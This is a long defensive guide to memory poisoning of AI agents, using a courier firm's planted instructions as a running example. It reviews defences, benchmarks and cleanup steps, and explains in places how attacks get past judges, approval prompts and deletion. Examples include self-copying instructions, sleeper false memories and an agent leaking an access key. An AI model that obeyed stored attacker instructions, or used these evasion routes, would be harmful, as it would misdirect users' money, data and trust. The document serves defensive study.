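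A second model can estimate each ingredient's influence, but its estimates may be wrong. If no ingredient exceeds the threshold, the system treats the new memory as trusted by default, so an attacker can remove the label by getting the second model to underestimate the profile's influence. A cautious builder can reverse this default, but this causes more false alarms.

Repeated rewriting can have the same effect. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimated influence started at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each rewrite. It would be about 0.31 on the fourth rewrite and 0.22 on the fifth, when a system with a threshold of 0.3 would drop the label. An assistant that tidies its notes every week could lose the label in just over a month.

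Ouyang and Hou also limit what each source may authorise. For a bank transfer, a trusted bill may supply the recipient, but an outsider's to-do list may not, even if both are in the context. When an argument comes from the wrong source, the program can deny the call, ask the user, remove the untrusted text and try again, or substitute a value from a trusted source. The assistant can still use the summary to answer a question about Tuesdays, but the program won't accept the courier's name from it.

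In a scripted test with no real model, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped only one. The researchers also ran six banking attacks with a real model they had deliberately set up to be vulnerable. All six succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with MemLineage. These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but six cases give little evidence of how it would perform in an office.

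The simplest way to avoid a mixed summary is for the program to save the manager's statement and the courier's claim as separate items, each with its own source, and combine them only when somebody asks a question.

### PerMIT

PerMIT (Jiang et al., October 2026) builds on CaMeL's separation but lets the main model choose each step as it goes. It trusts only what the user types and the exact values that somebody approves at a confirmation gate.

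Everything else goes into an untrusted part of memory. When the main model looks something up there, a quarantined reader with no tools searches the text, and the main model receives a handle, a reference that it can pass around but can't read. To read the value or use it in a sensitive tool, the main model has to send it through the gate, which displays the value, its source and the user's original instruction. A summary of untrusted text remains untrusted, so summarizing the courier's text can't give it authority.

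Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design and used a proof-checking program to verify the core of both proofs. First, any value reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or something the user approved for that tool. Second, hidden text can change the agent's behaviour only through what the gate displays. Both proofs assume that the labels and the display are accurate, and neither shows that an approved value is true.

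PerMIT was tested on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which an attack enters memory in one session and takes effect in another. The table gives usefulness, then the attack success rate. Usefulness is the harmonic mean of the agent's scores for seven abilities, so it is zero if the agent completely loses any one of them.

| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
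| Searchable memory, no defence | 82; 0% | 67; 10% | 54; 80% | 99; 20% |
| PerMIT, every request approved | 96; 0% | 91; 10% | 90; 10% | 86; 0% |
| PerMIT, every decision correct | 96; 0% | 91; 0% | 90; 0% | 86; 0% |
| PerMIT, the agent's own model decides | 90; 0% | 87; 0% | 89; 0% | 79; 0% |
| PerMIT, a small Qwen model (4B) decides | 77; 0% | 78; 0% | 50; 0% | 80; 0% |

GPT-5.4 lost 13 points of usefulness even when every decision was correct, and 20 when it made the decisions itself. The other three models became more useful in both cases, probably because PerMIT searches memory better. Giving the undefended agents the same search method would show more clearly how much usefulness the security measures take away. When the small Qwen model made the decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 were slightly less useful than with no defence. Two cruder defences in the same tests, one of which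 restricted untrusted tools, reduced usefulness to zero with every model and type of memory.

The attack success rates of 0% may also be less certain than they look. Every attack rate in the full results is a multiple of 5%, which suggests small samples. If each figure came from 20 trials, a true rate of up to about 14% would be compatible with no successes (one-sided 95% bound). Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested the decision-making models against attackers who adapt their wording.

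### GhostWriter and AM-Sentry

Many builders will find it easier to add a judge to an existing agent than to redesign the agent around labels. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), Torres, Shrestha and Misra tested this approach against an attack they call GhostWriter. An outside attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false detail, such as a new address for a colleague. The agent stores the detail and later sends mail meant for the colleague to the attacker.

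The researchers ran 16 attack scenarios on five memory systems, each with four fairly small models. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks. The high storage rate reflects the memory systems more than the skill of the attack, since these systems save nearly everything they receive. Once a later session had retrieved the memory, the attack changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time, so this figure isn't the share of all emails that eventually succeeded. Politely worded attacks also got past a detector that caught most of the blunt versions.

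Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for saving a memory and an optional screen for retrieving one. At the lowest level, a language model simply decides whether the memory would be useful. At the middle level, it gives four scores between 0 and 1, for the memory's origin $o$, reliability $r$, type $t$ and usefulness $u$. Ordinary code then calculates

$$U=0.6u+0.4r,\qquad V=t(1-o),$$

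and saves the memory if $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability score $V$ is below 0.6.

The courier could easily get past this formula. Contact information has a type score of 0.1, so its $V$ can't exceed 0.1 even if the source is completely unknown. A preference has a type score of 0.5, so its $V$ can't exceed 0.5. Both are below 0.6, so the courier's alias and its request to be the default would pass the vulnerability test whoever sent them, and only a low usefulness score could stop them. Even an outright instruction from a client would pass, because a client's email has an origin score of 0.5, which makes $V$ 0.5.

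The strictest level uses a seven-item checklist and rejects any memory that looks likely to change the agent's behaviour harmfully. A second model checks whether the text has manipulated the first model. The results below are for the politely worded attacks, which were the hardest to detect.

| AM-Sentry setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Middle level | At best, still stored 71% of attacks with GPT-5.4-mini and 70% with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
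| Strictest level | Stored 15% on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B |
| Strictest level and retrieval screen | Under 12% of attacks succeeded end to end, or 20% with Llama |

The restrictions did little harm to useful memory in most cases. Torres and colleagues built a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier details, and asked the agents to recall facts and carry out tasks. On one memory system, A-Mem, the strictest level or the retrieval screen lowered the score for matching the correct answer by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. Llama's score fell further because it rejected many legitimate memories. ExpeL, a system that learns from past tasks, also did worse as the rules became stricter.

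The attackers didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. AM-Sentry's scores are still a reasonable way to decide which writes to hold, but an office shouldn't use them to decide who has authority, because a courier's claim to be the usual courier can look useful, plausible and harmless and still be unauthorised.

### A layered defence on a live machine

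Zhao and colleagues tested a combination of defences in May 2026, using OpenClaw on a virtual machine with working email, chat and cryptocurrency accounts. They ran 169 attacks designed to steal information, disable security controls, run untrusted code or transfer money. Without the defences, between 10.7% and 29.6% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

The first layer searched incoming text for known injection patterns. The second examined each tool call before it ran, and allowed it, blocked it or sent it to a person for review. If a call matched several rules, the strictest applied. The researchers added seven rules for the sensitive resources in their set-up, including one for changes to system services and scheduled jobs.

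With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell from 27.2% to 0%. On 123 ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted about 1% of 899 tool calls, sending eight for review and blocking one. Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules with these attacks in mind and tested the defence on only one model. They also counted an attack as stopped once it went to a person for review, so the 0% rate holds only if that person rejects every such attack.

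None of the attacks tried to plant a memory, and none of the seven custom rules specifically covered the agent's memory files. The test does suggest that fixed rules on tool calls can stop harmful actions without constant interruptions. To protect against the courier, a builder would have to add rules for every write in the inventory, which would probably raise the interruption rate because saving a note is much more common than disabling a firewall.

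### Asking the user

A user's "yes" can authorise something the user never considered. Rehberger, who discovered SpAIware, demonstrated this in 2025 by giving Google's Gemini a document with an instruction to save a false memory if the user gave an ordinary reply. The user gave that reply for an unrelated reason, and Gemini took it as permission to save the memory. A simple provenance check would not have helped, because the reply did come from the user. The conditional attacks in MPBench exploit the same weakness.

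A "yes" typed into the conversation should never approve a change to persistent state. Instead, the program should show a separate confirmation dialog that the model can't control, with a button that approves one pending change. If the change differs by even one character from what the dialog showed, the approval should not count.

A good approval prompt shows the exact change, its source, its scope and how long it will last. It also includes the user's original request, because that often exposes the problem. If the program sent the courier's alias for approval, the prompt might contain the following.

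| Part of the prompt | What the employee would see |
|---|---|
| Exact change | "Our usual courier" changes from "not set" to this firm |
| Source | The firm's own supplier profile, opened today |
| Your request | Compare delivery prices |
| Scope | All deliveries, for everyone in the office |
| Duration | Until somebody changes it |

An employee asked "Remember supplier preferences?" would learn almost nothing about the change. The program should write the confirmation prompt itself and show outside text only as a clearly marked value, because a supplier who could write the explanation would make the change sound routine.

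The program also has to enforce the scope and duration it displays. PerMIT's gate approves an exact value for a particular tool, but doesn't limit the approval to one task, purpose or period. If an employee approves the courier's email address for a single enquiry, the assistant can use that address with the mail tool again later without asking, which makes the approval close to a standing permission.

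Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading prompts after seeing too many. There is little direct evidence on how it affects responses to memory prompts. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who always decides correctly and one who always approves, and left measuring human effort to future work. Zhao and colleagues counted prompts but didn't test how people answered them.

A simulated user who approves everything is a fair model of complete fatigue. With this user, attacks on PerMIT succeeded in up to 10% of trials, compared with none when every decision was correct. The rest of the design still gave some protection, but stopping the remaining attacks depended on the user reading the prompt.

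The number of approval prompts is easier to control than the attention people give them. At the review rate Zhao and colleagues measured, an assistant making 1,000 tool calls a day would produce about nine prompts. An office could reduce this further by having the program refuse clear violations without asking and by letting one person's approval apply to everyone. In a simulation of 120 PerMIT users, sharing approvals saved each user 2.36 confirmations, or 38%. Shared approvals also carry a risk, because the same persuasive wording may fool several reviewers.

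### The courier's three requests

The office's policy now combines these measures. Research sessions can't write to persistent state. The usual courier and the default courier are typed fields that only the office manager can set for the whole office, and both accept only approved suppliers. Scheduled jobs can read only approved sources and always have an end date. The program rejects changes that no user requested, and holds any change if the user's request for it relies on outside content.

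| The courier's request | What stops it | What the employee can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Record the firm as "our usual courier" | The session has no write tool, and no user asked for an alias | Ask the office manager to set the field |
| Follow the firm's update feed | The session has no scheduler, and the feed isn't an approved source | Check prices when needed, or ask for a job that reads the feed only as data |
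| Make the firm the default for deliveries | The session can't change settings, and the firm has no right to choose the default | Use the firm for one parcel without changing the default |

The assistant still reports the firm's price, and the program doesn't need to ask the employee anything. It might add a line to the answer saying that the profile contained requests to change the assistant's settings and that it made no changes.

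Suppose the employee likes the price and says, "Use them from now on." This is a real request for a lasting rule, but the employee has no authority to set one for the whole office. If the firm is an approved supplier, the program can offer to make it that employee's personal default. It can send the request for an office-wide change to the office manager. Three weeks later, when a colleague asks for "our usual courier," the program will use the manager's choice, or ask the colleague which courier to use if the manager hasn't chosen one.

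### Adopting a style guide from a web page

A policy that rejected all text from outside would also reject some sensible requests. For example, an office manager might find a style guide on a university's website and tell the assistant to follow it in customer newsletters from now on. A stranger wrote the guide, but the manager has the right to set this rule and has clearly asked for it.

The program fetches the page once and keeps that copy, because following the live page would amount to a subscription. A quarantined model then extracts the rules into fields such as spelling, date format and capitalization. If the page also recommends a printing firm or asks readers to send their drafts to an address, the program leaves that out because there is no field for it.

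Advice such as "write warmly but avoid jokes" doesn't fit in a structured field. The program can show the manager every line, save the advice as free text, and load it only when the assistant drafts a newsletter. The drafting step has no access to outgoing mail, contacts or settings, so a malicious line that the manager overlooked could affect the wording of a draft but couldn't send it.

The confirmation prompt lists the rules, names the university's web page as their source, limits them to customer newsletters and proposes a review in a year. Once the manager approves, the program records the page and the approval. It then follows the guide on the style of newsletters, but not on who receives them.

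Some risk remains, because a style rule can still serve its author's interests. A guide might require every newsletter to call a particular company "the leading provider", and that rule would pass every technical check described here. The manager would have to notice it in the prompt, so the prompt should list unusual rules and company names before routine rules such as those on punctuation.

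## Finding and removing an instruction already stored

The office's new policy stops the assistant from saving a supplier's rule today, but it doesn't remove one saved last month. That rule may be hard to notice. In more than half of the *MemHarmBench* trials with a retained rule, the agent made the attacker's choice in a task that otherwise looked normal. The supplier may also have rewritten its profile since then, so opening the page again would show nothing wrong.

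Microsoft advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references, which can sometimes expose an injected instruction. But an assistant that has stored "our usual courier is this firm" can truthfully reply that its notes list the firm as the office's usual courier, and an employee who asks would probably take that as confirmation. To find out where the rule came from, an administrator needs evidence independent of the assistant's explanation, mainly logs and copies of the assistant's earlier state.

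### Comparing the agent's state over time

The search works best as a routine, because it relies on copies that somebody made before the trouble started.

1. Take a snapshot of everything in the inventory before and after each session that reads outside content, and list the changes. A nightly snapshot is cheaper, but it can mix the changes from several sessions.
2. For each change that could affect a later task, look for the user message that asked for it. If there is none, or only a "yes" to some other question, treat the change as suspect.
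3. Run a fixed set of test tasks on a copy of the current agent and on a clean copy, which has the same model and software but no saved state. Look into any task where the two make different choices.
4. Review every new recipient, source and schedule, even if a user message seems to explain it. There are usually few of these, and a bad one can misdirect money, parcels or data.

The snapshots have to be stored somewhere the agent can't write to. The logs should show which session made each change, what the agent had read by then, and which memories each later session loaded. Provenance records make the second step quick. Without them, the administrator has to match the time of each change to a transcript, so the office should keep transcripts for as long as it keeps the memories that came from them.

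A difference in the third step may have a harmless cause. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that memories from harmless tasks can also change how an agent behaves in later, unrelated ones. An office assistant should also differ from a clean copy because it has learned the office's preferences. To separate these explanations from an attack, the administrator can do a third run, removing only the suspect entry from a copy of the current agent and repeating the task several times. If the wrong courier no longer appears when the entry is removed, and appears again when it is restored, the entry is very likely the cause.

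Reading through the entries is a poor substitute for this test, because someone who judges them by their wording could delete a harmless one and leave the cause in place. *MemPoison* (Gao, 2026) reports that defences applied when an agent saves a memory can let through records that look harmless and do damage only later, when the agent retrieves them together with others or a trigger appears. *DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in behaviour, instead of only flagging suspicious content.

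Removing one entry at a time can fail to identify the source of a rule if two entries contain it, because the agent still follows the remaining copy and neither entry appears responsible. *MemAudit* (2026), a method for auditing memory after an incident, combines causal attribution with a search for structural anomalies. Any such audit depends on someone noticing the harm and on logs that show which memories the agent retrieved.

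The order of tool calls can be another clue to a stored instruction. *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* (Leong, 2026) studied agents that use a memory tool to look up where to send an email. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to call the memory tool before the mail tool. This pattern wouldn't appear in an assistant whose notes load automatically, because there is no lookup to log.

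### Choosing test tasks

A test task can expose a stored rule only if the rule would change what the agent does on that task. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) measures how much this matters for "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a document plants a false memory about the user that has no effect until a later conversation makes it relevant.

Each of the 700 cases pairs a realistic document, such as a news article, patent or legal filing, with a false memory that the attacker wants stored. In 500 cases, the memory is meant to change what the assistant says, for example by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it is meant to change what an agent does, such as where it uploads files. One language model wrote the attack text and another criticised the failed attempts, until they produced a template that worked with many documents and false memories.

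The researchers then mixed 400 of the false memories with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original documents. Half of the new tasks were on a subject related to the false memory. The table shows how often each model stored a false memory when it managed its own memory, and how often it acted on a false memory in its context during related tasks.

| Model | Stored, to change answers | Stored, to change actions | Used in answers | Used in actions |
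|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

Unrelated tasks rarely exposed the false memory. When a separate program chose which memories to load, it picked the false one in at least 90% of related tasks, but in only 3% to 8% of unrelated conversations and 13% to 18% of unrelated agent tasks. The whole attack, from document to later behaviour, succeeded in related tasks 41.0% to 73.9% of the time for answers and 3.0% to 66.0% of the time for actions, but never more than 5% of the time in unrelated tasks.

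A weekly check that asks the office assistant to summarise a report would therefore almost certainly miss the courier's alias. The test set needs at least one task for each kind of choice the assistant can store. Such tasks include sending a parcel with "our usual courier", paying a known supplier or choosing a tool.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of the memories meant to change actions, but it acted on such memories in 60% of related tasks when researchers supplied them. So an office that switches to a more cautious model should still search the old model's stored memories.

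Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose the 25 from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result shows that such attacks carry over to real products but doesn't measure how often a new one would work. Some defences helped a lot until the attacker adapted. An automatically improved system prompt cut the storage rate of the answer-changing memories to 6.2% for Kimi K2.6, but attack text written with knowledge of that prompt raised it to 64.6%.

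### Slow drift and delayed triggers

An agent that behaves normally just after reading a suspicious page may still misbehave later. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina examined 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The Regina researcher describes the study in a Conversation article republished by Stuff. The study covered four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Slow-drift and backdoor-trigger attacks could escape evaluations that examined one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions. Some attacks looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took effect, so an improving score doesn't show that the danger has passed.

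*ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT, says the study appeared in *IEEE Access* and points out that simulated attacks can't show how common real ones are. Both articles support checking an agent over a series of sessions, but neither gives detection rates or names the models, so they don't show how long that series should be.

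Nightly snapshots can also miss slow drift. Suppose the courier's feed first describes its service as reliable, a week later as a good choice for fragile parcels, and a month later as the office's standard. Each change to the notes looks minor compared with the previous night's copy. An administrator should also compare the current state with a fixed snapshot from several months ago, and keep the results of the test tasks together to make gradual changes visible.

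### What Microsoft's search queries find

Microsoft published three search queries that security teams can use to check whether "Summarize with AI" links have reached their staff. The queries cover links in email, links in Teams messages, and clicks recorded by Safe Links, Microsoft's link-checking service. Each query looks for web addresses that contain the name of an assistant or its maker, including Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and extracts any prompt from the address. It reports a match if the prompt contains "remember", "memory", "trusted", "authoritative", "future", "citation" or "cite". The queries search a week of records, which an administrator can extend to 30 days.

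Keyword searches of email and click records don't cover an assistant's memory. An email match shows that somebody received a link, and a click match shows that somebody opened one. The administrator still has to check that person's stored memories to find out whether the assistant saved anything. Some matches will also be innocent, since a prompt that asks for a summary and tells the assistant to cite its sources contains one of the keywords.

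A search with no matches is weak reassurance. A prompt that asked an assistant to treat a firm as the "usual" choice "from now on" might contain none of the seven keywords, although Microsoft tells users to watch for "from now on". A request in another language could also go undetected. The email and Teams queries don't cover a button on a website, but Microsoft suggests running similar searches on web proxy logs and browser history. A link that somebody clicked in February would be outside the 30-day limit by April.

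None of the three queries would find the courier's profile, however the profile was worded, because the assistant opened it with a browser tool and there was no link containing a prompt.

### Why deleting one entry may fail

Deleting the alias from the notes file works if that is the only copy. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) designed attacks in which stored text leads the agent to make more copies of it.

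One version of the attack, written by researchers, targets sliding-window memory, which keeps the most recent text and drops the oldest. A planted instruction would normally disappear once enough new text arrived. Here, the instruction is to reopen the attacker's page before each action, so a fresh copy enters memory before the old one drops out. If an administrator deletes the stored copy while a running session still has the instruction in its context, the agent can reopen the page and store it again.

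In retrieval memory, a stored instruction about shopping might never load while the agent is booking a flight. The attack avoids this by surrounding the instruction with sentences on many common subjects. A search for entries about couriers could then miss a copy stored with text about flights.

In the sliding-window test, the instruction stayed in memory for more than 20 rounds, while ordinary injections eventually disappeared. In the retrieval test, the database accumulated about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for a task, about 23 were malicious. Three defences that changed only the prompt left the attack success rate above 60%.

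The 240 copies came from more than one entry. Yang and colleagues ran 300 rounds of tasks designed to lead the agent to the poisoned page, so the agent stored fewer than one copy per round on average. They tested two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, in simple agents that could search the web, open pages and run commands. The attack worked about 77% of the time when memory kept the raw history, but only about 3% to 15% when the agent saved reflections or condensed lessons. The lower range is probably a better guide to agents that rewrite what they save.

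Copies can also appear without such a design. In *Bad Memory*, one model moved a planted rule into another instruction file, and a second model put it into the user's code. iXBT reports that Unit 42 used injections in a test to alter an Amazon Bedrock agent's session summaries, which carried the instructions into later sessions. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such leftovers "persistent descendants". It cites SkillJack, a study in which 80.0% of attacks that worked through an agent's skills persisted after the researchers deleted the original poisoned records.

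Even deleting every copy may not restore the right behaviour. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example of an agent that stored the same mistake as a raw observation, a factual statement and a short answer. Several repair methods deleted all three memories, but the agent still answered wrongly, in some cases because useful context was also lost. The methods that recovered the right answer replayed the task from its log.

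### The order of a cleanup

A cleanup should follow an order that stops the agent from undoing it.

1. Stop scheduled runs, end open sessions and block the source. Otherwise a feed can deliver new text, or a running session can write the rule back, while the cleanup is under way.
2. Preserve the logs and a full copy of the current state where the agent can't reach them. They show what the rule did, and they contain legitimate changes that a rollback will remove.
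3. Trace everything derived from the source. List what the agent wrote in the session that read it, then what later sessions wrote after loading any of those items, and continue until nothing new turns up.
4. Restore a known good state from before the agent first read the source. A snapshot from just before the first symptom may already contain the rule.
5. Revoke exposed credentials, and give new ones only to the restored agent, since a surviving rule could leak the replacements. If the logs show that an outsider already has a key, revoke it immediately, whichever step the cleanup has reached.
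6. Retest before turning the scheduled runs back on.

The trace has to cover summaries, skills, settings and files as well as memory entries, and it may have to cover other people's agents. Habler told Help Net Security that one poisoned memory can spread to another user's conversation or to a subagent, a helper agent that does part of a task. Even if a session loaded the rule, that doesn't prove the rule influenced everything the session wrote, so somebody has to check each item the trace finds.

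The assistant should not do its own cleanup, because it would load the planted rule along with the cleanup request, and its automatic memory might then save an account of the incident that includes the rule.

Selective deletion avoids a rollback, but it often removes harmless memories too. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested 24 combinations of memory system, agent software and model. In cases where poisoning had succeeded, repairs removed the malicious content 86.3% of the time but preserved the required harmless memories only 62.5% of the time. They did both in about 56% of these cases.

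*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, reports that provenance and rollback were the most effective ways to recover a poisoned memory store. Its developers also wrote the benchmark behind that claim, so an independent test would be welcome. Detectors that examined only the content of memories scored 0.036 on the benchmark's recovery measure, close to the score for doing nothing. No automatic method could remove an instruction embedded in an otherwise legitimate memory without also destroying the legitimate part, so *memorywire* quarantines such entries for a person to review.

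### Cleaning up after the courier

Suppose the assistant read the courier's profile on 2 March, before the office adopted its new policy, and on 23 March a colleague notices the wrong firm's label on a parcel. The administrator suspends the assistant's jobs, ends its sessions, blocks the firm's website, and copies the logs and current state to a separate drive. The last snapshot from before the visit is dated 1 March. Comparing it with the current state shows six changes.

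| Date | Change | Where it came from | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | "Our usual courier" means this firm | The firm's profile | Leave out |
| 2 March | The firm is the default for deliveries | The firm's profile | Leave out |
| 2 March | A daily job follows the firm's feed | The firm's profile | Leave out |
| 9 March | Parcels for the clinic need a signature | A message from the office manager | Put back |
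| 12 March | The firm's contact card has a new payment address | The feed | Leave out, and check recent payments |
| 16 March | Parcels go out on Tuesdays with the usual courier, whom the note names | Weekly tidying, which merged a message from the manager with the alias | Put back only the part about Tuesdays |

Restoring the 1 March snapshot removes all six, including the clinic's signature rule, and nobody may notice until a parcel goes missing. The administrator finds the manager's original message in the preserved log, confirms with the manager that the rule still applies, and enters it again with the manager as its source. The administrator doesn't copy the entry from the compromised notes, though that would be quicker, because text from the feed may have changed its wording since 9 March. The administrator also re-enters the rule about Tuesdays from the manager's own message, because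 the merged note contains the courier's name.

The administrator also finds in the log that, after one of the feed's updates, the assistant entered an access key for the office's order system into a form on the firm's website. The administrator revokes the key at once and issues a new one only after restoring the assistant. The rollback can't recall parcels or reverse payments, so somebody has to check every booking since 2 March.

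For the retest, the administrator asks a copy of the restored assistant to send a parcel with "our usual courier". The assistant should ask which courier to use. It should require a signature for a parcel to the clinic, and it should not try to fetch the feed. The administrator repeats these tasks after the next weekly tidying of the notes, in case the tidying reads a surviving copy of the rule.

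The preserved copy of the compromised assistant helps to decide how many runs are enough. Suppose it books the wrong firm in 20% of test runs. If the rule had survived the cleanup unchanged and the runs were independent, the chance of seeing $n$ clean runs in a row would be

$$(1-0.2)^n.$$

If the compromised copy booked the wrong firm in 20% of runs, a restored copy that still holds the instruction has a 33% chance of passing five test runs, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the compromised copy booked the wrong firm in 60% of runs, four clean runs are enough. The administrator should also have the restored copy read a saved version of the courier's profile, with the new policy in force, to check that it doesn't store the same three requests again.
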